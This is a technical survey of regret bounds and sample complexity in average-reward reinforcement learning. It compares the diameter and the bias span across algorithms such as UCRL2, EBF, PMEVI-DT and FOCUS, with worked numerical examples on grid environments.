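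This is a numerical version of an example that Bartlett and Tewari use to show that the gap between span and diameter can be arbitrarily large. Their theorems cover *weakly communicating* MDPs, in which the states form two groups. In the first group, some policy leads from any state to any other. The agent eventually leaves the second group for good, whatever it does. Their printed example doesn't meet this definition, because one action lets the agent stay in the waiting room forever. Removing that action doesn't change the span.

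The same reasoning applies to the MiniGrid door that the agent can open but never close. If the best reward lies beyond the door, the span is at most the time the agent needs to open the door and reach that reward. But with a trap, such as a pit with no exit, no single ρ* holds for every state, and a finite span can't restore the guarantee.

### What remains when the span is zero

Suppose an environment has 1,000 rooms, each with its own slot machines. After every play, the agent moves to a random room, whichever machine it played. The best machine in each room pays 0.6 on average, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. Reaching a particular room takes 1,000 steps on average, so the diameter D is 1,000. No room is a better place to start than any other, so the span is 0.

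The learner still has to solve 1,000 separate bandit problems, which together can cause regret of order √(SAT). For this reason, Shihab and colleagues count any span below 1 as 1 in their formulas. The diameter does not increase this regret, because a wrong choice loses some reward on that play but does not affect where the agent goes next. The expression √(DSAT) is about 32 times larger than √(SAT).

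The environment that switches between six Atari games every 50 million steps has a diameter of at least 250 million. But its span is below 1,000 if each game starts afresh when its turn comes, good play earns the same average reward in all six, and the worst position in a game is worth at most 100 less total reward than the best.

If one game gives a reward of 1 per step and the other five give none, the span is much larger. Starting at the beginning of the rewarding game rather than just after its end is worth about 42 million in total reward. But the learner can't influence when that game comes up, so this difference affects its regret only once, through its starting point. In this case even the span overstates the difficulty of learning.

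### Experiments that separate span from diameter

Shihab and colleagues tested the difference in a pilot experiment. They built a corridor with a diameter of 27.3 and changed only its rewards, which changed the span but not the travel times. Their learner assumes that no two states differ in bias by more than a certain width. One copy of the learner used the true span as that width, and another used the diameter. The figures are average regrets over 40,000 steps and 24 random seeds.

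| Span | Regret of the learner given the span | Regret of the learner given the diameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9 | 6,597 | 11,703 |
| 5.5 | 3,394 | 7,705 |
| 3.0 | 1,964 | 4,889 |
| 2.0 | 1,425 | 3,729 |

With the diameter fixed, regret fell more than fourfold for the learner that knew the span and threefold for the one that knew only the diameter. Using the diameter in place of the span raised regret by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6.

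The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the span, because changing the rewards also changes how much the learner loses by a single wrong action. This may be why regret fell almost in proportion to the span, when a square-root law predicts a fall by a factor of only 2.3. The learner's planning routine is a heuristic with no proof that it stays optimistic or converges, and the experimenters told the learner which next states were possible. A follow-up with eight spans showed the same pattern, but it reused the pilot's four spans, so it is not an independent replication. All runs used one type of corridor.

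Two other experiments in the same paper held the span at zero and varied the diameter. In a six-state environment, average regret over 20,000 steps was 2,003 at a diameter of 6.25 and 2,088 at a diameter of 25. If regret grew in proportion to √D, it would have doubled. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the trend is a rise of about 200. The other experiment compared a ring-like environment with one where the agent travels through a hub. The ring-like environment had a diameter of 22.5 with 10 states and 47.5 with 20 states, while the hub environment had diameters of about 1,540 and 2,157. Average regret over both sizes was only 3% higher in the hub environment.

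### Environments without chance

On the parking grid, the span equals the diameter, yet regret can stay low over a long run if every move always succeeds. Ortner analysed this kind of environment with an algorithm called UCycle, which maps the environment and then looks for the best loop. When moves are deterministic, an agent that follows a fixed policy eventually repeats a loop of states, so the best average reward is that of the best loop.

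Each switch to a new loop takes up to D steps, so frequent switches can cause large regret. Ortner describes an example with two states, where staying gives a reward of 1/2 and moving to the other state gives none. A learner that always picks the state that currently looks better ends up moving on every third step. It averages a reward of 1/3 per step instead of 1/2, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

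UCycle avoids this by staying in its chosen loop until it has doubled the number of times it has tried one of the loop's actions. With 100 states and 10 actions, it switches loops at most about 17,600 times in 10⁸ steps and 30,900 times in 10¹² steps. Moving between loops adds at most D to the regret per switch, so a run 10,000 times as long raises the limit on this part of the regret by only about 75%, compared with a hundredfold increase for regret that grows like √T.

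The rest of Ortner's bound also grows with log T, but it depends on the length of the longest loop and on the gap in average reward between the best and second-best loops. The longest loop can be much longer or much shorter than the diameter. If every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1 but the longest loop passes through all S states. Ortner also gives a network in which no loop has more than three steps but the diameter is (S − 1)/2. Ortner left open whether the bound must depend on the length of the longest loop.

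### The variance of the bias

For environments between those with fully predictable moves and those with the slow random crossings of the lower-bound proof, the relevant quantity is how much chance can change the agent's prospects in a single step. For each state and action, let V be the variance of the next state's bias, which is zero when the next state is certain.

In the two-state block of the lower-bound proof, a crossing happens with probability 4/D and changes the bias by about D/8. The variance is therefore about (4/D) × (D/8)² = D/16, or about 12 when D is 200. The regret in the proof grows like the square root of this variance, which also explains the √D factor.

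*Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (Talebi and Maillard, 2018) proves a lower bound on regret of 0.0123·√(V_max·SAT), where V_max is the largest V in the environment. The proof uses Jaksch and colleagues' environments with slightly different probabilities. Like their bound, this one has to allow a different MDP for each algorithm, although the theorem is worded as if a single MDP were hard for every algorithm.

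They also calculated these quantities for a version of RiverSwim, the chain in which a swimmer tries to move upstream. As the number of states rises from 6 to 100, the span rises from 6.3 to 140.6, but V_max stays at 0.63. This is because each attempt moves the swimmer by at most one state, and each state is worth only about 1.43 more than the one below it. The swimmer moves up with probability 0.35 and down with probability 0.05, so the variance is 0.4 × 1.43² − (0.3 × 1.43)², or about 0.63, for a river of any length.

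A robot's grid can also grow in diameter while the variance stays the same. If half of all moves fail on the parking grid, the diameter and the span are both 36 for d = 10 and 396 for d = 100. One successful move changes the bias by 2, so the variance is 1 on both grids. In long runs, the regret of an algorithm by Zamir and colleagues depends mainly on the accumulated variance, so on such a grid the main part of its guarantee grows like √(SAT), without the extra factor √D.

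Suppose instead that all moves on the 100 by 100 grid work, but at each step the parked robot has a 1 in 198 chance of falling through a trapdoor to the opposite corner. It then spends half its time walking back, so ρ* is about 1/2 and each fall loses about 99 in reward. The variance in the corner with the reward is about 49, and it grows in proportion to the diameter. Long distances raise the worst-case regret when rare events can carry the agent far from the reward, but ordinary movement, even when unreliable, doesn't have this effect.

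Talebi and Maillard derived their upper bound for an existing algorithm, KL-UCRL. For RiverSwim with 100 states, their guarantee is about 8,000·√T, leaving out logarithmic factors, while the original guarantee for UCRL2 is about 1.6 million·√T. The proof covers only environments in which every policy keeps returning to every state. The bound still depends on the diameter D through a term of order D√T, though that term is small for RiverSwim.

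### Regret in one given environment

In a fixed environment, a good learner's regret eventually grows only with log T, as the guarantee for UCRL2 showed. Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on this growth for multi-armed bandits in 1985, and later work extended it to environments where every policy visits every state. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) extended it to all communicating MDPs.

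Their result applies to *consistent* learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every environment of the class. This excludes learners that do well in one environment by always repeating the same action. The regret of a consistent learner is at least K·log T, up to terms that grow more slowly, where K depends on the environment. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) then gave an algorithm that achieves K·log T in every communicating MDP, so the lower bound cannot hold with a constant larger than K.

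K is the smallest total expected reward that a learner can lose while gathering one unit of evidence against every *confusing* environment. An environment is confusing if it looks identical to the true one as long as the learner acts optimally, but has different optimal policies. The learner has to rule out these environments by trying actions, and each trial loses some expected reward and adds some evidence against them. The plan of trials must be physically possible, so the learner has to enter each state as often as it leaves it.

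The diameter doesn't appear in this definition, and it may not affect K at all. Suppose two slot machines stand at opposite ends of a corridor, 1,000 steps apart. One pays a coin 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the learner knows everything except these two figures. Each play of the worse machine earns 0.1 fewer coins on average and adds about 0.0204 units of evidence, so K is 0.1/0.0204, or about 4.9. K would be the same if the machines stood side by side, because the learner can play the worse machine many times on each visit.

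In a run of a million steps, K·log T is about 68. But one round trip along the corridor takes 2,000 steps and loses about 1,200, and K·log T doesn't reach 1,200 until T is about 10¹⁰⁶. The formula is correct as T goes to infinity, but in any run a learner could complete, the distance between the machines matters far more than K.

If both machines paid 60%, the learner would have to keep visiting both to check that neither was better. Boone and Maillard call this *co-exploration* and prove that a consistent learner's visits to every optimal part of the environment must grow faster than log T. In the corridor, each walk from one machine to the other loses about 600. Boone's algorithm keeps the total loss from these walks growing more slowly than log T, so it doesn't add to K either.

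Boone and Maillard prove that computing K is intractable in general, as is merely checking whether a given plan gathers enough evidence. Boone shows that a tiny change in the environment can make K jump, so a learner can't simply calculate K from estimated probabilities and has to smooth the problem first.

The 100-state environment from the lower-bound proof shows how the two kinds of bound are compatible. Suppose the learner knows everything except the success rates of the 200 candidate actions. One trial of an ordinary candidate loses 0.001 and adds about 4 × 10⁻⁸ units of evidence, so each candidate adds 25,000 to K, for a total of about 5 million. After 10⁸ steps, K·log T is about 92 million, but a learner that ignores the good action loses only 50,000. The logarithmic formula falls below that learner's loss, and so becomes informative, only after about 260 billion steps. Until then,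 the regret can grow like √T or faster.

In this environment, unlike the corridor, a larger diameter raises K. Increasing the permitted diameter from 200 to 800 and halving the good action's advantage, to keep it equally hard to detect, doubles K to about 10 million.

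## How close do learning algorithms come to the lower bound?

The lower bound shows that no learner can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √(DSAT), but not that any learner can achieve this order. UCRL2, the algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues published with the bound, has a guarantee of order DS√(AT), which is larger by a factor of √(DS). Later algorithms closed this gap, but the first of them were guaranteed to reach the optimal rate only in impractically long runs.

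The examples below use the 10-by-10 parking grid, where a robot earns 1 for each step it begins in one corner. The grid has 100 states and 4 actions, and its diameter and bias span are both 18. The permitted probability of error, δ, is 0.05 in every formula that uses it.

### How UCRL2 works

UCRL2 divides the run into episodes and follows one policy in each. The environment never restarts between episodes. The algorithm does four things in each episode.

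1. For every action in every state, UCRL2 computes the average reward so far and the fraction of trials that led to each next state.
2. It forms the set of *plausible* MDPs, whose rewards and transition probabilities lie close to these averages. After N trials of an action, the differences between the plausible and observed probabilities, added up over all next states, may be at most d = √(14·S·log(2At/δ)/N), where t is the current step.
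3. It finds the plausible MDP that offers the highest average reward, together with a policy that earns this reward there.
4. It follows that policy until the number of trials of some action in some state has doubled, and then starts a new episode.

With high probability, the true environment is in the plausible set, so the planned average reward is at least about as high as the best achievable one. The regret in an episode is therefore at most roughly the amount by which the plan overestimates what the robot earns. The robot loses almost nothing if the plan is right, and otherwise it collects data that shrink the plausible set.

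The planner can be very optimistic, because step 3 lets it move a probability of up to d/2 from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. Suppose the robot has tried every move in every cell 250,000 times, for a total of 100 million steps, and every move has worked as expected. Then d is about 0.36, so the planner can still give any move an 18% chance of taking the robot straight to the rewarding corner, although this has never happened.

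Under the doubling rule, UCRL2 replans at most about 8,400 times in 100 million steps on this grid. Keeping this number small matters because, in the regret proof, each change of policy can add up to D to the regret.

### Where the diameter enters the guarantee

The planner gives each state a value, which is the most total reward a robot starting there could expect over a given number of steps in the most favourable plausible environment. Jaksch and colleagues show that the values of any two states differ by at most D.

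The bias span can't exceed D because a robot in a worse state can travel to a better one in at most D steps on average. The same reasoning applies here because the plausible set includes the true environment, so the planner can use the true environment's routes.

The values of any two states differ by at most D, which limits the error a wrong transition probability can cause. If the planner puts too much probability on one next state and too little on another, its prediction is off by the misplaced probability times the difference in value between the two states. The true and assumed probabilities both lie within d of the observed ones, so the misplaced probability is at most d and the error is at most D × d.

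Since d is proportional to √(S/N), a step with an action the robot has tried N times adds regret of order D√(S/N), ignoring logarithms. If the robot spreads T steps evenly over the SA pairs of states and actions, the sum of 1/√N over all steps is about 2√(SAT). The total regret is therefore of order D√S × √(SAT), or DS√(AT).

The full regret bound of 34·DS√(AT log(T/δ)) is weak in practice. On the grid, it exceeds 1 per step, the most a learner can lose, for about the first 450 billion steps. Dividing 34 by the lower bound's constant of 0.015 doesn't measure the gap between the two bounds because, as Shihab and colleagues point out, the upper bound holds with high probability and contains a logarithm, while the lower bound concerns expected regret and has no logarithm.

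### Replacing D with its square root

UCRL2's limit d depends on how often the robot has tried an action but not on what happened. This wastes information, because the probability of an outcome that never occurred in 250,000 trials is much less uncertain than that of one that occurred in half of them. *Bernstein inequalities* take this into account. If an outcome occurred in a fraction p of N trials, the uncertainty in its probability is of order √(p(1 − p)/N), plus a term of order 1/N.

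*Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2019) analyses UCRL2B, a version of UCRL2 with such limits. In the example with 250,000 successful trials of each move, these limits reduce the largest plausible chance of a jump to the corner from 18% to about 0.06%.

The limits also allow a better analysis of random environments. When the robot acts optimally, its bias changes by at most 1 per step on average, because its reward on any step differs from the best average reward by at most 1. A robot in the best state can therefore fall to the worst state only about once in D steps, even if the span is as large as D. This keeps the variance per step to order D, as in the two-state block, whereas ignoring variance would mean allowing for D². Regret grows like the square root of the variance, so the factor of D in the regret becomes √D.

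Fruit and colleagues prove a regret of order √(DΓSAT) + D²S²A, up to logarithmic factors, where Γ is the largest number of next states that one action can lead to. If every action can lead to any state, Γ equals S and the gap to the lower bound is a factor of √S. But a robot whose move either works or fails can end up in only two places, so Γ is 2 and the gap is a constant factor.

The second term, D²S²A, doesn't grow with T, but it dominates in short runs. If every move on the grid has a single outcome, the first term overtakes it after D³S³A steps, or about 20 billion. In longer runs, UCRL2B already came within constant and logarithmic factors of √(DSAT) for movement in space, needing only the lists of states and actions in advance.

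Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, stated a regret of order √(DSAT) for every communicating MDP. Their algorithm, UCRL-V, bounds the combined probability of every group of next states. There are 2^S such groups, but the paper shows that the planner needs to check only S of them. UCRL-V also replans earlier than UCRL2, as soon as the ratios of new to old trials, summed over all actions, reach 1.

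If the theorem by Tossou and colleagues is correct, their efficient algorithm, UCRL-V, closed the gap for the diameter in 2019. But Boone and Zhang present their 2024 algorithm as the first tractable one with optimal regret, and neither their comparison table nor the one by Zamir and colleagues includes UCRL-V. Until someone reconciles these accounts, it is safer to treat the theorem as a claim than as a settled result.

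### Removing the last factor of √S

The factor √S arises because UCRL2 allows for errors in S different probabilities at once. It has to, because the valuable next states aren't known in advance. If the bias of every state were known, the robot would need to estimate only one number for each action, the average bias of the next state. The uncertainty of an average doesn't grow with the number of possible outcomes, and learning would amount to solving a separate bandit problem in each state.

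Zhang and Ji's *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* uses this idea in an algorithm called EBF. The robot doesn't know the biases, but it can estimate differences between them from its own trips. If it travels optimally from one state to another, its total reward on the way, minus the best average reward for each step taken, equals on average the first state's bias minus the second's. On the grid, a trip to the corner from a cell ten moves away earns nothing for ten steps, while the best average is 1 per step, so the cell's bias is 10 below the corner's.

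A learning robot doesn't travel optimally or know the best average reward, so its estimates of the difference in bias between two states contain errors. Zhang and Ji show that the robot's regret so far limits this error, which also shrinks as the robot repeats the trip between the states. Their algorithm, EBF, discards every plausible model whose biases conflict with the estimates. Its regret is at most 490·√(HSAT) times the square root of a logarithm, where H is an upper bound on the span. The learner must know H in advance.

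EBF has two drawbacks besides needing H. Nobody knows an efficient way to carry out its planning step, because one of the constraints is not convex and a search can get stuck far from the best solution. Its guarantee also reaches the optimal rate of √(span × SAT), up to constants and logarithms, only after a very long initial period called the *burn-in*. According to Zamir and colleagues, the burn-in is of order span⁶S⁴A⁴ + span⁶S⁶A² + span³S¹²A³ steps. For the grid's size and span, this is about 4 × 10²⁹ steps.

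*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) solved the first two problems. Its algorithm, PMEVI-DT, estimates bias differences from trips between states, as EBF does, but uses them in two computationally efficient operations. After each round of planning, it lowers any state values that conflict with the estimated differences. It also limits how much the planner can gain from uncertain transition probabilities, according to how much the bias of the next state varies. The algorithm doesn't need to know the span in advance, because it assumes a span of at most T^(1/5), which grows with the length of the run.

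The third problem got worse. Ignoring logarithms, the guarantee is √(span × SAT) + span × S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20). The second term grows only slightly more slowly than the first, as T^(9/20) rather than T^(1/2). The first term overtakes the second when T^(1/20) reaches √span × S²A, or about 170,000 on the grid. A run ten times as long raises T^(1/20) by only 12%, so the burn-in is about 4 × 10¹⁰⁴ steps.

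A burn-in is the time before a proven bound applies, and an algorithm may do well long before then. Boone and Zhang added their planning method to existing algorithms and tested them on a five-state version of RiverSwim. Without advance information about the biases, the modified algorithms performed almost identically to the originals. Most of the regret came early, when the learner had made too few trips for its estimates to rule anything out. On a three-state version, telling the learner in advance how much better each state was than the one below greatly reduced the early regret.

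### The 2026 algorithm

In March 2026, Zamir and colleagues presented an algorithm with a much shorter burn-in, the Fully Optimizing Clipped UCB Solver (FOCUS). FOCUS plans with the observed transition frequencies and adds a bonus to each action, instead of searching through a set of plausible environments. The bonus is larger for actions that have been tried few times and those whose next states vary widely in value. Like UCRL2, FOCUS replans whenever the number of times an action has been tried doubles.

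Three features of the planning step produce the better guarantee.

- FOCUS *clips* the values, so no state's value can exceed the lowest one by more than a chosen limit H. This prevents extreme optimism without any estimates of bias differences. The idea comes from SCAL, an earlier algorithm.
- It discounts future rewards slightly, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by (1 − 1/T)^k. This makes the planning calculation converge and adds at most about twice the span to the regret.
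- It repeats the planning calculation until the values settle. Earlier algorithms that used discounting started with very high values and updated them once per step. With such weak discounting, these values would fall too slowly, and the regret guarantee would include a term larger than T.

If H is at least twice the span, the regret of FOCUS is at most of order √(Var × SA) + ΓHSA, up to logarithmic factors. Here Var is the variance of the next state's value, summed over the steps the robot takes. Talebi and Maillard's earlier guarantee used the largest variance of any action, even one the robot seldom tries, and it grew with √T even in deterministic environments.

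Var is at most of order span × T in a long run, for the same reason that large falls must be rare. With H set to twice the span, the regret is therefore at most of order √(span × SAT) + span × S²A in every weakly communicating environment. In a deterministic environment, Var is zero and Γ is 1, so the bound shrinks to order span × SA, which is 7,200 on the grid. On the same grid, √(span × SAT) is about 850,000 after 100 million steps and 8.5 million after 10 billion. Unlike Ortner's algorithm, FOCUS doesn't have to be told that the environment is deterministic.

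However, the omitted constants are large. With no variance, the bonus is 32·H·log(9S²AT/δ)/N. On the grid, with H = 36 and a run of 100 million steps, an action tried 39,000 times still has a bonus of 1, the largest possible reward. Trying all 400 pairs of cells and moves that many times takes about 16 million steps, so the actual regret may be far above 7,200.

FOCUS counts as efficient because its computing time is polynomial in the problem's size, of order S³A²T. But a run of 72 million steps on the grid would still need about 10¹⁵ elementary operations.

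### Comparing the burn-ins

When the learner knows the span, the burn-in of FOCUS is span × S³A, or 72 million steps on the grid. When it doesn't, FOCUS sets the clipping limit H to √(T/(S³A)), which grows with the run length T. On the grid, H reaches the span of 18 when the run is about 1.3 billion steps long, so the burn-in for an unknown span is span² × S³A.

Zamir and colleagues use span² × S³A for an amount of regret in their abstract and for a number of steps in their comparison table, so this figure is easy to misread. When the span is known, the extra regret is span × S²A, or 720,000, while the burn-in is 72 million steps, the point at which √(span × SAT) reaches 720,000.

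When the span is unknown, the theorem proves the optimal rate once T reaches span² × S³A. Not knowing the span therefore makes the burn-in 18 times as long on the grid, a factor equal to the span. Applying the same conversion to the regret figure in the abstract would give a burn-in of about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, which is far too high, because that figure only reflects the fact that a learner can't lose more than 1 per step during the burn-in.

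Like the formulas, the table leaves out constants and logarithms. The EBF figure only indicates the scale, because Zhang and Ji's theorem assumes at least 20 actions.

| Algorithm | Guarantee in long runs | Must know the span | Efficient to compute | Burn-in on the grid, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | No | Yes | Never reaches the optimal rate |
| UCRL2B | √(DΓSAT) | No | Yes | Doesn't reach it in general |
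| EBF | √(span × SAT) | Yes | No | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span × SAT) | No | Yes | 4 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| FOCUS, known span | √(span × SAT) | Yes | Yes | 7.2 × 10⁷ |
| FOCUS, unknown span | √((span + 1) × SAT) | No | Yes | 1.3 × 10⁹ |

Some burn-in is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove that for any learner, some environment with diameter at most D makes its expected regret at least T/4 in every run of T ≤ DSA/32 steps. For the grid, DSA/32 is only 225 steps. Together with the older lower bound, this result implies that no learner can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √(span × SAT) + span × SA. When the span is known, FOCUS's guarantee has an extra factor of S in the second term. Zamir and colleagues conjecture that a better algorithm or proof could remove this factor, but they expect that to be difficult.

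### The price of not knowing the span

Zamir and colleagues prove that every learner that doesn't know the span, not just FOCUS, needs a similarly longer burn-in. Their proof uses two environments that look the same until the learner makes a rare discovery.

Both have a home state, where staying pays 1/2 per step. Trying to leave pays nothing and succeeds with probability 1/B, where B is a large number. If the robot succeeds, it reaches a second state that pays 1 per step. In the first environment, it can stay there forever, so the span is B. In the second, it returns home after one step, so the best policy is never to try to leave, and the span is 1/2.

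Suppose B is 10,000 and the run lasts a million steps. In the second environment, the optimal rate allows a regret of about √(span × T), or 700, leaving out constants. Each attempt to leave loses about 1/2, so a robot that stays within that regret can make only about 1,400 attempts. Until it gets out, it can't tell the two environments apart, so it also makes only about 1,400 attempts in the first one, where its chance of getting out is at most 14%. If it fails, it loses at least 1/2 per step, so its expected regret in the first environment is at least 430,000. The optimal rate there would give a regret of about √(10,000 × 1,000,000), or 100,000.

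A single learner can achieve the optimal rate in both environments only if √T is at least of order B, so the burn-in is of order span². A learner that knows the span doesn't face this dilemma, because it never needs to leave if the span is 1/2, and persisting is worthwhile if the span is 10,000.

Not knowing the span also weakens the guarantee for deterministic environments. Because H rises with T, the second term of the regret bound grows like √(SAT) even when the variance is zero. Zamir and colleagues suggest first estimating the diameter in a limited number of steps and then using the estimate as H. If the diameter is finite, the regret in a deterministic environment then stays below a fixed power of DSA, however long the run.

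The argument for a longer burn-in applies to guarantees stated in terms of the span. In both environments the diameter D is about B, because the trip from home to the second state takes B steps on average. A guarantee that grows with D therefore allows the robot enough regret to search for the second state. So the argument doesn't rule out a diameter-based guarantee with a shorter burn-in for a learner that knows neither the span nor the diameter.

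## How much more experience does a larger environment demand?

A regret bound also determines how many steps a learner needs. Dividing √(DSAT) by T gives an average loss of √(DSA/T) per step. For this loss to fall to a target ε, the run has to last about

T = DSA/ε²

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving the target quadruples the count, and enlarging the environment raises it in proportion to DSA.

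Doubling the side of a square grid quadruples the number of cells and doubles the length of trips, so the learner needs about 8 times as much experience. In a cubic grid, the number of cells grows eightfold and trips still double in length, so the learner needs about 16 times as much. The table applies the same calculation to other environments, with the number of actions fixed.

| Environment | Enlargement | States | Diameter | Experience |
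|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of rooms with one-way doors | Twice as many rooms | × 2 | × 2 | × 4 |
| Square grid | Twice the side | × 4 | × 2 | × 8 |
| Chain with p = q = 0.2 | Twice as many places | × 2 | × 4 | × 8 |
| Cubic grid | Twice the side | × 8 | × 2 | × 16 |
| Lock with ten keys | From three digits to four | × 10 | × 1.3 | × 13 |

These counts are for the hardest environments with a given S, A and D, and a grid whose moves always work takes far fewer steps to learn. They also assume a learner that reaches the optimal rate. The guarantee for FOCUS includes a second term, span × S²A, which matters more than the first once the number of states exceeds 1/ε. With a target ε of 0.01, that means any parking grid with more than 100 cells. Each doubling of the side then multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by 32 instead of 8.

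### When the target is a share of the reward

A loss of 0.01 per step is a demanding target for the parking robot, whose best average reward is 1. The delivery robot, which earns its reward on arrival, can earn at most 0.01 per step on a 100 by 100 grid, so a learner that never delivers anything meets that target. A fairer target is a loss equal to a fixed share of the best average reward, such as 10%.

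The bias span is a better guide than the diameter for this calculation, because the best algorithms' regret depends on the span. The experience needed becomes span × SA/ε², where ε is 10% of the best average reward. For parking, the span grows like d and S like d², so the experience grows like d³. For delivery, the span stays below 2, but S grows like d² and ε shrinks like 1/d, so the experience grows like d⁴.

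| Side d | Steps for parking | Steps for delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720,000 | 7.2 million |
| 100 | 792 million | 79 billion |
| 1,000 | 799 billion | 799 trillion |

At ten moves a second, 720,000 steps take 20 hours and 79 billion take 250 years. Doubling the side length multiplies the experience needed by about 8 for parking and 16 for delivery, even though the delivery robot has the smaller regret.

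### Learning from a simulator

A large environment can demand more experience because the learner needs many observations and because it has to travel to make them. A simulator removes the travel by letting the learner sample a random next state from any state and action, as many times as needed. The learner only has to recommend a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, with a probability of error of at most δ. Reward lost during learning doesn't count.

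*Bellman Residual Bracketing*, which Matthew Zurek and Yudong Chen published in November 2026, establishes how the number of samples grows in this setting. The learner uses the most obvious method. It draws the same number of samples for every state and action, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for that estimated environment. The total number of samples it needs is of order

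SAD × log(SA/δ)/ε²

Zurek and Chen also prove a lower bound of the same order for every learner that fixes its number of samples for each state and action in advance. Earlier results for the diameter had extra logarithmic factors in 1/ε. The method doesn't require D as an input. A version for the bias span replaces D with the span, but it requires an upper bound on the span in advance.

The diameter appears in the formula even though the learner never travels, because a robot that later follows the recommended policy does travel and may need up to D steps to undo each wrong action. The two-state block from the regret proof shows where the factor comes from. In that block, an action that raises the average reward by ε has a chance of success 16ε/D higher than the other actions, and detecting that difference takes about D/(64ε²) trials. With D = 200 and ε = 0.0005, this is 12.5 million trials,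 and there are on the order of SA candidates to test.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 120 million, before counting differences inside the logarithms. The upper bound has a constant of 54², or 2,916, and the lower bound, restated for the same diameter and error, has a constant of about 1/41,000. The theorems therefore show reliably how the sample count changes when a grid gets larger, but they are a poor guide to how many samples a particular grid needs.

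### Learning by acting

A learner without a simulator has to travel to each state it wants to try. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) gives an algorithm for this setting that needs on the order of SAD²/ε² steps when ε is small. One would expect the extra factor of D if each useful observation required a trip. On a 100 by 100 grid, it would multiply the experience needed by 198.

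*Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (Wang, October 2026) showed that the extra factor is avoidable. Its learner first explores, rewarding itself more for actions it has tried less often. It then uses the visit counts from this phase to decide how many fresh samples of each action to collect. After collecting them, it computes a lower limit on its chosen policy's average reward and an upper limit on the best possible average reward. It stops if the two limits are within ε of each other and otherwise tries again with a larger budget.

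The saving comes from sampling each state in proportion to how often the agent visits it, rather than sampling all states equally. Suppose an agent leaves state 1 for state 2 with probability 0.01 per step, whatever it does, and always returns on the next step. It spends about 1% of its time in state 2, so collecting equal numbers of samples from both states takes about 50 steps per sample, compared with one step per sample when sampling in proportion to visits. Fewer samples from state 2 are enough because errors about a rarely visited state affect the average reward less.

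If every action has at most two possible outcomes, as on a grid where moves sometimes fail, Wang's bound is of order

2DSA + SA(span + 1)/ε² + SAD/ε

The first term covers exploration, the second covers precision, and the third covers the imbalance between states the learner enters and leaves during a finite run. On the 10 by 10 parking grid with ε = 0.01, they come to about 14,000, 76 million and 720,000 steps. The first and third terms together add only about 1% to the second.

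For such environments, Wang proves that learning by acting and learning with a simulator take the same order of steps in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, whenever ε is at most 1/32. If an action can lead to any state, the proof also requires ε² times the smaller of S and D to be at most 1, so with ε = 0.01, either S or D must be at most 10,000. This result and Zurek and Chen's both assume that the learner knows the rewards in advance and must learn only where actions lead.

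When the learner has to act in the environment, a bound on the number of steps it needs can't leave out the diameter. Tuynman and colleagues proved that no polynomial in S, A, 1/ε and the span can bound that number. They also showed that a learner can't measure the span first with few samples, even with a simulator. In their three-state example, two policies have nearly the same average reward, but the span is 1/2 if one is better and very large if the other is. Finding out which is better can take arbitrarily many samples.

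### The price of exploring at random

These counts assume a learner that deliberately seeks out states and actions it has rarely tried. Many practical learners explore by taking occasional random actions, which can require far more experience than the diameter suggests, because D measures travel by the best route.

On a 25 by 25 grid, the shortest route between two random cells averages 16.6 moves. A robot that picks every move at random takes at least 650 moves on average to reach a random cell, according to the formula for Kemeny's constant.

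DeepSea, a triangle of cells where the agent goes left or right at each layer, is a long-standing example of a worse case. If the only reward is in one bottom corner, the agent must choose the same direction at every layer to reach it. With n layers, random choices do this about once in 2^(n−1) descents. They reach the corner about once in 5,000 steps with 10 layers, once in 10 million with 20, and once in 16 billion with 30. From 10 to 30 layers, the diameter rises only from 18 to 58 and DSA from about 2,000 to 54,000, so the exponential growth comes from how the learner explores, not from distance.

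### Grids of side 5 and side 25

Riemer and colleagues compared grids of different sizes in one small experiment. An agent starts at an arbitrary cell and receives a reward only when it reaches a goal that stays fixed across episodes. They tested four standard methods and two of their own, tuned each method's settings, including the rate of random exploration, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

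After 100,000 steps, the standard methods had an average regret of 0.077 to 0.117 per step on the 5 by 5 grid and 0.056 to 0.060 on the 25 by 25 grid. Less reward was available on the larger grid, so its lower regret does not mean it was easier. If the start is random in every episode, the average distance to the goal is 3.2 moves on the small grid and 16.6 on the large one, so the best possible average rewards per step are about 0.31 and 0.06. The table gives regret as a share of those rewards.

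| Method | Regret, side 5 | Share of best rate | Regret, side 25 | Share of best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy Q-learning | 0.081 | 26% | 0.057 | 95% |
| Off-policy Q-learning | 0.077 | 25% | 0.056 | 93% |
| Dyna | 0.101 | 32% | 0.060 | 100% |
| Model-based n-step learning | 0.117 | 37% | 0.059 | 98% |
| On-policy ρ-learning | 0.048 | 15% | 0.016 | 27% |
| Off-policy ρ-learning | 0.036 | 12% | 0.019 | 32% |

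On the large grid, the four standard methods lost almost all the available reward. This comparison is approximate because the results varied between seeds by about 0.04, more than the goal's position alone can explain. If each run also kept a fixed starting position, the best reward rate would average about 0.09, and the standard methods would have lost about two thirds of it.

Riemer and colleagues introduced ρ-learning methods, which keep a table of estimated transition probabilities. For each possible policy change, the methods solve a system of equations for the long-run share of time spent in each state, then use these shares to calculate the new average reward directly. The methods did much better, but solving the equations is practical only when there are few enough states to list.

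The grid's size determines its diameter, but this experiment doesn't measure the diameter. Two sizes are also too few to establish a growth rate, especially when most methods performed close to the minimum on the larger grid.

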